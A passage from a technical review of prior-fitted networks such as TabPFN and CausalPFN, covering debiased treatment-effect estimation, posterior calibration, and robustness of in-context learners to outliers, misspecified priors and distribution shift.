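The clustering did not tighten as covariates were added, so Linero's argument does not fully explain it. The TabPFN result also depends on treatment assignments that the researchers had to add, because TabPFN's prior has no treatments. A prior concentrated near zero shows that bias is likely, but nobody can compute the exact size of that bias in a PFN's posterior. If the prior gives some probability to strong confounding, the estimate may still converge to the truth, but possibly too slowly for valid intervals.

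### Correcting one estimate

The augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator adds a correction to each patient's term in the plug-in estimate:

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ [μ₁(xᵢ) − μ₀(xᵢ) + wᵢ(yᵢ − μₐ(xᵢ))]

The weight wᵢ is 1/π(xᵢ) for a treated patient and −1/(1 − π(xᵢ)) for an untreated one, and μₐ is the prediction for the treatment the patient received. Subtracting ψ from the expression in square brackets gives the efficient influence function. This function is the counterpart of the score in a parametric model, and its variance is the efficiency bound V.

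Suppose an outcome model ignores both the hospital and the cut, and predicts a 13.5% risk for everyone. Its plug-in estimate of the effect is zero. Now take a Michigan patient who had the cut and developed pancreatitis. The residual is 1 − 0.135 = 0.865, and the correction is 0.865/0.27 = 3.2. A patient in the same group without pancreatitis contributes −0.135/0.27 = −0.5. Adding up the corrections in each group gives:

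| Group | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|
| Michigan, cut | +30.3 |
| Michigan, no cut | −8.7 |
| Indiana, cut | −11.2 |
| Indiana, no cut | +22.1 |

The total is 32.4. Dividing by 570 patients gives 0.057, the same 5.7 points found by comparing patients within hospitals, so the propensity score fully corrects the error from the useless outcome model. With a correct outcome model, V is about 0.57, so the standard error is √(0.57/570), or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 11.9 points.

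A correct outcome model would likewise make up for a wrong propensity score. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is roughly the product of their errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is fast enough for valid intervals.

### Correcting a whole posterior

Yiu and colleagues apply the same correction to every draw from a posterior:

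1. Draw an outcome model and a propensity score from their posteriors.
2. Draw random weights for the patients that add up to one (the Bayesian bootstrap).
3. Average the bracketed AIPW terms with these weights.
4. Repeat many times. The results form the corrected posterior for the ATE.

The first step requires a posterior over whole functions, not just a PFN's separate prediction for each patient. Suppose a network predicts the treatment effect for each of 400 patients with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the average effect is 0.005 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. The individual predictive distributions are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the uncertainty in the average.

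Melnychuk and colleagues recover the functions with martingale posteriors, using the copula update that starts from TabPFN's prediction. They extend it so that a simulated patient changes the predictions for similar patients more than for dissimilar ones, which produces smooth functions. For CausalPFN, they take the propensity score from TabPFN, because only TabPFN, of the PFNs they reviewed, predicts both outcomes and treatments.

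The corrected posterior has the Bernstein–von Mises property under several assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The covariates must include everything that influences both treatment and outcome. No dataset can confirm this, whichever method the analyst uses.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of patient must have a real chance of receiving either treatment. An analyst can look for estimated propensities near 0 or 1, but with a PFN these estimates come from the network under test.
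- **Fast enough convergence.** The product of the errors in the outcome model and in 1/π must shrink faster than 1/√n. Measuring these errors requires the true functions, so a user can check the rate only in simulations.
- **Limited flexibility.** The posterior functions must not be too irregular, although splitting the sample can replace this condition.

The convergence assumption is the hardest to defend for a pretrained network, because Nagler's analysis suggested that a fixed transformer's bias may stop shrinking as data accumulate. If so, the assumption would eventually fail.

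### What happened in experiments

Melnychuk and colleagues tested TabPFN and CausalPFN on synthetic data with strong confounding (about −0.5 on their scale), on a benchmark of 747 infants, and on 77 datasets from a 2016 causal inference competition. They recorded where the true effect fell within each posterior over repeated datasets, and measured how far the distribution of these positions was from uniform. They did not report coverage. Over 40 runs, even a calibrated method would have an average distance of about 0.14 by chance. A distance of 1 means that the true effect always lay at the extreme edge of the posterior or beyond, so a 95% interval never contained it.

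The table shows this distance for the synthetic data with 25 covariates, with propensity scores from TabPFN and the copula update.

| Training rows | TabPFN, plug-in | TabPFN, corrected | CausalPFN, plug-in | CausalPFN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
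| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The correction helped most at 500 and 1,000 rows, but calibration was still poor at those sizes. With 100 rows, it hardly changed TabPFN's result. With 5,000 rows or more, it made TabPFN worse, although the paper's text describes an improvement up to 5,000 rows.

Melnychuk and colleagues trace the failure on large datasets to TabPFN's estimates of propensities near 0 and 1, where small errors change patients' weights the most. Estimating a propensity of 0.06 as 0.12 cuts a treated patient's weight from 17 to 8, while estimating 0.50 as 0.56 cuts it only from 2.0 to 1.8.

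On the infant data, which have almost no confounding on this scale, calibration was good with or without the correction. On the competition data, correcting TabPFN gave the best-calibrated posterior on 57% of datasets. The benefit was most consistent on datasets with confounding above about 0.25, a level that the PFN priors rarely produce.

Mourao and colleagues did measure coverage, but only for methods without the one-step correction. They simulated 1,000 datasets of each size from the pancreatitis data, and report these figures for 95% intervals:

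| Method | 200 patients | 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 76.3% | 67.4% | 54.3% |
| Plug-in with TabPFN | 83.9% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Plug-in with logistic regression | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Weighting by TabPFN's propensity score | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.2% |

CausalPFN's average error was about 3 percentage points, or half of the true effect, at every sample size. Its intervals became less than half as wide as the data grew, so more data made them less reliable. The TabPFN plug-in's error fell from 4.3 to 2.6 points as the data grew fivefold, but it would have fallen to 1.9 points at a rate of 1/√n.

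Confounding may not be the only cause. Mourao and colleagues point out that a flexible model may give the treatment variable too little weight, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The raw difference in this dataset is also close to zero, so the two biases are hard to tell apart. Fitting separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients raised TabPFN's coverage to 93.7% at 1,000 patients. In a second scenario, on chemotherapy for breast cancer, weighting by TabPFN's propensity score gave 91% to 93% coverage, compared with 67% to 70% for CausalPFN.

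The best coverage evidence for the one-step correction comes from another Bayesian model. Yiu and colleagues applied the correction to Bayesian regression trees on the 2016 competition data, and the corrected trees were the only method they compared that reached the target coverage in every set-up.

### Building the correction into training

The alternative is to change what the network learns. *Learning to Fluctuate* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where smoking lowers birthweight by 150 grams on average. A network trained mostly on effects near zero might estimate a reduction of about 75 grams, and its estimates from repeated samples at the same hospital would centre on the wrong value.

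In ordinary causal pretraining, the label for a simulated dataset is its true effect, so the ideal output is a posterior mean. Zhang adds the average of the efficient influence function over the dataset's rows:

label = true effect + (1/n) Σ φ(rowᵢ)

This sum is the AIPW estimate computed with the true outcome model and propensity score, both of which are known because the data are simulated. The network therefore learns to approximate an efficient estimator. A separate output predicts V, which gives the standard error.

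In the normal example, the influence function is y − μ, so the label equals the sample mean and the ideal network returns it without shrinkage. Removing the shrinkage lowers the error for means far from zero, such as μ = 3, but slightly raises the average error over the prior. Adding half of the influence term would leave half of the shrinkage.

Zhang tested the method mainly on simulated tables with 256 rows and four types of patient. Coverage was 95.2% in a typical case. When the true effect grew from 0.025 to 0.15 in partly real data, coverage fell from 97.2% to 91.9%, while coverage with ordinary labels fell from 100% to 11.2%. With weak overlap, one version had only 70.6% coverage because it estimated the variance at a third of its true value. On a randomized job-training study, the average estimate was 0.096 against a benchmark of 0.111, so some shrinkage remained.

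Zhang's theory bounds the average distance between network and label over the training tasks. It extends to most tasks that the simulator could produce, but offers no guarantee for a population outside that range. The two approaches therefore fail in different places:

| | Correction after prediction | Correction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model and propensity score | Estimated from the user's data | Known from the simulator |
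| Work for each new dataset | Many posterior draws | One pass through the network |
| A different target quantity | New formula, same network | New labels and new training |
| Main risk | Poor estimates of the two functions | A population unlike the training tasks |

In *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026) also move the correction into training, by changing either the labels or the prior. They prove that both versions match the convergence rates of classical corrected estimators, but only for an idealized PFN that reproduces its posterior exactly. They show that a more diverse prior can slow convergence if no correction is made.

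A correction may be unnecessary for some priors. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that the ordinary posterior mean is efficient if the prior is nearly flat at the scale of the sampling error and its complexity grows slowly with the sample size. Their transformer learns from true effects alone, and one network estimates several target quantities. In their experiments, coverage was close to the intended level, and inference took about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

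Their guarantee holds for all but a vanishing share of populations drawn from a distribution close to the training prior. Guaranteeing the same result for one fixed population, such as the patients of a particular hospital, and for every network with nearly minimal training loss would require exponentially more simulated datasets as the prior's complexity grows.

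## Robustness to outliers, wrong models and shifted data

The treatment-effect studies assumed that every row of the data was correct and that the true task resembled one of the simulated tasks. A procedure is robust if it stays stable when such assumptions fail. These assumptions can fail in three ways, and a procedure that is robust to one may not be robust to another.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
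|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Some observations are wrong | A clerk types 62 instead of 6.2 |
| Misspecification | No task in the assumed model or training prior matches the true one | Outcomes follow a curve, but the prior contains only straight lines |
| Shift | Deployment tasks differ from training tasks, or queries differ from the context | Most context rows describe young patients, and most queries describe old ones |

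### One wrong value among five

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean and a median of 3. Changing 5 to 500 raises the mean to 102 but leaves the median at 3. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far. In large samples, it is 0 for the mean and 50% for the median. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), least-squares regression also has a breakdown point of 0, and minimizing the median of the squared errors instead of their mean raises it to the maximum of 50%.

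For small amounts of contamination, statisticians use the influence function, which *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) gives as

IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)] / ε as ε approaches 0

Here T(F) is the estimate for a distribution F, and Δₓ puts all its probability on the value x. For the mean, the influence is x minus the mean, which can be arbitrarily large. For the median of a standard normal distribution, its absolute value is at most about 1.25. If 1% of the data equal 50 and the rest follow a standard normal distribution, the mean moves by 0.5 and the median by about 0.013.

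A trained network has no formula for T, but a tester can trace the curve by experiment. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes itself as the first study to do this for amortized inference. It builds an artificial dataset from the quantiles of a distribution, so chance plays no part, then contaminates the dataset with one value and records how the estimate changes as that value moves. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) defines breakdown by the prediction function instead of the parameters, which suits a network that returns only predictions. A predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1, so experiments on classifiers usually measure how much accuracy falls instead of breakdown.

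### The simulated noise determines the response to outliers

Suppose the clerk's error changes the last outcome in the three-observation prompt from 6.2 to 62. The table shows the predictions at x = 4.

| Method | With 6.2 | With 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 8.1 | 56.0 |
| One linear attention layer that imitates a gradient step | 7.6 | 52.2 |
| Exact Bayesian prediction, normal noise | 8.0 | 55.0 |
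| Exact Bayesian prediction, one outcome in ten has noise with a standard deviation of 50 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

The first three predictions are linear in the outcomes, so raising the last outcome by one unit raises each of them by at least 0.8, however large that outcome already is. Under the prior that allows occasional wild outcomes, 62 is far more probable as a wild value than as an ordinary one, so it has almost no effect on the posterior.

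A network trained only on tasks with normal noise should be as sensitive to outliers as least squares. One trained on tasks with contaminated data may learn a robust rule, and its developer only has to change the simulator, not the loss function.

### Corrupted examples in small transformers

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the corrupted examples. It proves that the adversary can make a trained linear attention layer return any chosen prediction by replacing one example. The paper attributes this to the gradient step that the layer imitates and notes that least squares has a similar weakness.

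In eight-layer standard transformers tested on noiseless tasks with 20 inputs and 40 examples, changing the inputs of one example was often enough to control the prediction, while changing only outcomes generally took several examples. Longer contexts helped against a fixed number of corrupted examples but not against a fixed proportion. One would expect this of a method that averages, because each example's weight shrinks like 1/n as the number of examples n grows, while the total weight of a fixed proportion stays the same. Deeper networks were not consistently more robust.

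Training on corrupted prompts made the networks considerably more robust. Networks trained with three corrupted examples per prompt also resisted attacks that corrupted seven. Adding 100,000 steps of such training to an ordinary network worked about as well as using corrupted prompts from the start. Accuracy on clean data fell moderately with training against corrupted outcomes and very slightly with training against corrupted inputs. Anwar and colleagues caution that linear regression is a simple task.

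Their experiments also limit the argument from mechanism. Corruptions designed for least squares or for a gradient step did not control standard transformers in the same way, and they often did not transfer between large networks that differed only in their random seed. A network can therefore match least squares on clean data, as in the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, and still respond to outliers differently from least squares.

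*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) relates training on corrupted data to the best robust classifier for normally distributed classes, and finds a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analyse classification when some training examples contain an added outlier pattern and have random labels. A linear attention layer trained on such data classifies new tasks accurately only if fewer than half of the examples in the prompt are corrupted.

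Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has a gate that gives little weight to corrupted examples and to those far from the query. Mamba can tolerate prompts in which close to 100% of the examples are corrupted, provided that the new prompt contains fewer corrupted examples than the training prompts did on average. It needs more training than linear attention does. The guarantee of Li and colleagues also requires new outliers to be combinations of patterns from training, so it is weaker than a breakdown point, which allows any corruption.

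### Corrupted tables

Most of the evidence on tabular foundation models compares them with other methods. When Qu and colleagues replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones in six low-noise datasets, TabICLv2 tended to deteriorate less than tree-based methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that four kinds of corrupted context hurt a newly trained neural network at least as much as three foundation models. Distorting the features with smooth increasing functions hurt the neural network about twice as much as the foundation models, which is consistent with the foundation models having a training prior that already includes such distortions.

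In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) added irrelevant features and wrong labels to TabPFN's input and found that its attention concentrated more on useful features in later layers. Attention patterns alone are weak evidence, as the ablation experiments on TabPFN showed.

*VIP-COP* (2026) tested heavy contamination by replacing half of the rows, or half of the features in wide tables, with noisy ones. Most of the methods it compared performed much worse. The paper's own method held up better because it filters corrupted or irrelevant data out of the context.

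### Label noise and the trade-off with efficiency

A robust method is usually less efficient than a non-robust one when the data are clean. For example, the median has an efficiency of 0.64 relative to the mean for normal data. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* that TabPFN avoids this trade-off in classification when some labels are wrong.

The simulations compared TabPFN version 2 with nearest neighbours and linear discriminant analysis on two problems with five features. In the first, the classes are normal with equal variances, and 90% of cases belong to class 1. Linear discriminant analysis is an efficient method for this problem when the labels are clean. In the second, the boundary between the classes is curved. Each training label was flipped with probability ρ, between 0.1 and 0.4, and the methods were tested on correct labels, with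 1,000 repetitions.

With clean labels, TabPFN matched the best possible classifier above 2,000 rows and was more accurate than both competitors. With 30% of labels flipped (ρ = 0.3), it came close to the best possible classifier at 5,000 rows or more. Discriminant analysis failed on the first problem because flipped labels distort its estimates of the class distributions. At this flip rate, 79% of the cases labelled 0 actually belong to class 1.

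This kind of noise is comparatively easy to resist. If p is the true probability of class 1 at some input, the probability of an observed label of 1 is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

which is above ½ exactly when p is. Any method that learns the noisy probabilities well enough therefore finds the right class. The distance from ½ shrinks to 40% of its original size at ρ = 0.3 and to 20% at ρ = 0.4, so the higher noise level requires roughly four times as much data. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a large gap between these two levels in small samples.

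The network's classifications are robust, but its probabilities are badly calibrated for the true labels. At ρ = 0.3, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66, which is what a network that learns from the flipped labels should output. The experiment did not include extreme values or errors that depend on the features, so it supports the claim about the trade-off only for random label flips at these sample sizes.

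### When no task in the prior fits

When a model is misspecified, more data can narrow the posterior without bringing it closer to the truth. Suppose the outcomes follow y = x², so that the prompt is (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), but the prior contains only lines through the origin, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The exact Bayesian prediction at x = 4 is 10.1, with a 95% credible interval from 9.1 to 11.1, but the true value is 16. Repeating the same three inputs many times would shrink the interval around 10.3, the prediction of the best-fitting line, whose slope is called a pseudo-true value.

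Trained transformers can behave similarly. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested them on kinds of functions absent from training. The transformers performed much like a method that uses gradient descent to fit a function from the training class to the examples in the prompt.

TabPFN's prior is far broader, but Zhang and colleagues found a simple case in which version 2 fails. In a linear regression with 100 features whose coefficients all equal 1, it did much worse than least squares, and more data did not help. When at most ten of the 100 features mattered, it tended to beat the lasso. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prior contains few linear tasks in which every feature matters, but they could not check this because the simulated datasets are private. Rarity alone would not fully explain the failure, because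 with enough data an exact posterior normally approaches the truth if the prior gives some weight to tasks close to it. Either the prior practically excludes these tasks or the network approximates the posterior predictive distribution (PPD) poorly for them.

Scientists face the same problem when they train a network on simulated data to return posteriors for a simulator's parameters. If the simulator cannot reproduce reality, even the exact posterior may settle on a pseudo-true value. The network may also be far from that posterior, because training did not include data like the real observations. Three recent remedies address simulators that are wrong in this way:

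- *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and adapts the summary of the observed data that the user enters into it.
- *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains a network to return power posteriors, which raise the likelihood to a power β. In the example with ten normal observations, β = ½ increases the posterior standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.41. Users can vary β to see whether their conclusions are stable, but a wider posterior can still be centred on the wrong value.
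- O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, learn an explicit model of the difference between simulator and reality. This requires several real observations, though not their true parameters.

### Shifted queries

Under covariate shift, the queries have a different distribution of inputs from the context, but the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way. An exact Bayesian predictor needs no correction for this, because the PPD is already conditional on the query's input. (This assumes that the distribution of inputs carries no information about the regression function.)

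Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN version 2 on functions of one input between 0 and 1. Five sixths of the context rows were below 0.5, and five sixths of the queries were above it. Without adjusting for this shift, TabPFN beat a kernel method designed for covariate shift on four of five functions, and with 800 or more rows it matched or beat a version of that method tuned using the true function. The exception was a V-shaped function. Even the smallest context had about 83 rows in the sparser half, so the test did not require extrapolation.

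They also created shifts in two real datasets by resampling the test rows with unequal weights. The table shows mean squared errors over ten repetitions.

| Dataset | TabPFN | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, reweighted for the shift | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise, first shift | 3.1 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| Airfoil noise, second shift | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Concrete strength, first shift | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 97.2 |
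| Concrete strength, second shift | 5.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 120.6 |

TabPFN was the most accurate throughout. But without the errors on unshifted test data, we cannot tell how much of its lead comes from robustness and how much from better predictions in general.

Results were less favourable under natural shifts. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN version 2 with boosted trees on nine datasets from two benchmarks of real distribution shifts. Boosted trees were more accurate under both covariate shift and concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes, though the gap was smaller under covariate shift. Some of the datasets had up to 50,000 rows, but the developers presented version 2 as a model for up to 10,000, so dataset size may explain part of the gap.

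### Tasks outside the training range

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks instead of the queries. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs whose coefficients formed a unit vector. In training, this vector lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction, but in testing it could point anywhere.

When the training angle was below about 120°, the networks did well only on directions covered in training. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all directions, including the opposite one. With noisy outcomes, the threshold was about 135°. For a training angle of 120° and a task pointing the opposite way, the closest training task is 60° away, and choosing it would give a mean squared error of 1. The networks did far better because they did not follow the exact Bayesian predictor for their training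 prior. That predictor is restricted to the range of the prior.

The result is less surprising in ten dimensions, because an angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions. But Goddard and colleagues found nearly the same threshold in three dimensions, where 120° covers only 75%. Networks trained on narrow ranges beat least squares when there were few examples, so specialization made them more efficient on familiar tasks but less robust on others.

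These experiments used new coefficients in functions of a known form and did not shift the inputs. TabCon's average coverage also stayed near 95% on function types left out of its training. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs shifted, when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, or when the coefficient vectors were at right angles to all those in training.

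Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee for reweighted tasks. The training prior mixes regression functions of different smoothness, and the deployment tasks all have one of these levels of smoothness. The average squared error in deployment is at most

4R√((χ² + 1)E) + 2 × (average squared error of the posterior mean)

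R bounds the size of the regression functions, and E is the network's average squared error in training minus that of the posterior mean. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift. If deployment uses only a share s of the training tasks, in their original proportions, χ² + 1 equals 1/s. With R = 1 and E = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.004 without a shift and 0.04 if deployment uses 1% of the training tasks. E would have to be 100 times smaller to bring the term back to 0.004.

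If the network is large enough and has enough training data, the first term becomes negligible, and the error shrinks at the best possible rate for the given smoothness, uniformly over all shifts up to a chosen size. The theorem does not give the required network size. In simulations with 30 examples and five inputs, the errors were close with and without a shift.

The bound is infinite for tasks that the prior cannot produce. It is usually also infinite for a single fixed task, because that task's share of the training tasks is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the exact posterior mean attains the best rate for every function in the class, so a guarantee for a single task still requires a bound on the network's own error for that task. They leave heavy-tailed noise, and therefore many kinds of outliers, to future work.

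*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a bound that allows the tasks to shift a limited distance in any direction, including outside the prior. The bound implies that the tolerable distance grows with the square root of the size of the attention heads. The proof assumes that a trained layer of linear attention computes ridge regression exactly, but a single frozen layer cannot do this, as explained earlier. The computer-checked derivations start after this assumption, so they do not verify it. Ridge regression also gives the same predictions whatever the size of the heads, so it is unclear how larger heads could make it more robust. The bound is therefore not a guarantee for real networks, although synthetic experiments followed the predicted pattern closely.

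### Detecting datasets outside the prior

Users can detect these failures with labelled data, which would make them less harmful. In the example with y = x², an observed outcome of 16 at x = 4 lies eight predictive standard deviations above the prediction. In the example with 100 equal coefficients, a user who held out some rows would find that least squares predicts them better than TabPFN does.

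Shifts are harder to detect when the new cases' outcomes are unknown. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a review of a study that searched TabPFN's internal activations for signs of harmful shifts. The study found that concept shift can't be detected in this setting. For example, if new patients have the same characteristics as before but respond differently to a drug, the unlabelled queries contain no sign of the change. For covariate shift, tests using the internal activations did no better than tests that work with any model. A test based only on the network's predictions did better than two established methods, Detectron and D3M.

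Disagreement between independently trained networks is another signal that can be computed without observed outcomes. Hülskamp and colleagues expect it to grow outside the prior, because training does not constrain the networks there. But on real data, imperfect training and an unfamiliar task can both contribute to disagreement, so a high value does not identify the cause. The networks can also share a mistake, so a low value does not prove that their predictions are reliable.

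Held-out rows from the user's table can reveal a poor match between that table and the prior, but not a later change in the data. Conformal intervals do not account for such a change either, because they assume exchangeability. To detect a later change in how outcomes depend on inputs, the user has to collect new outcomes.
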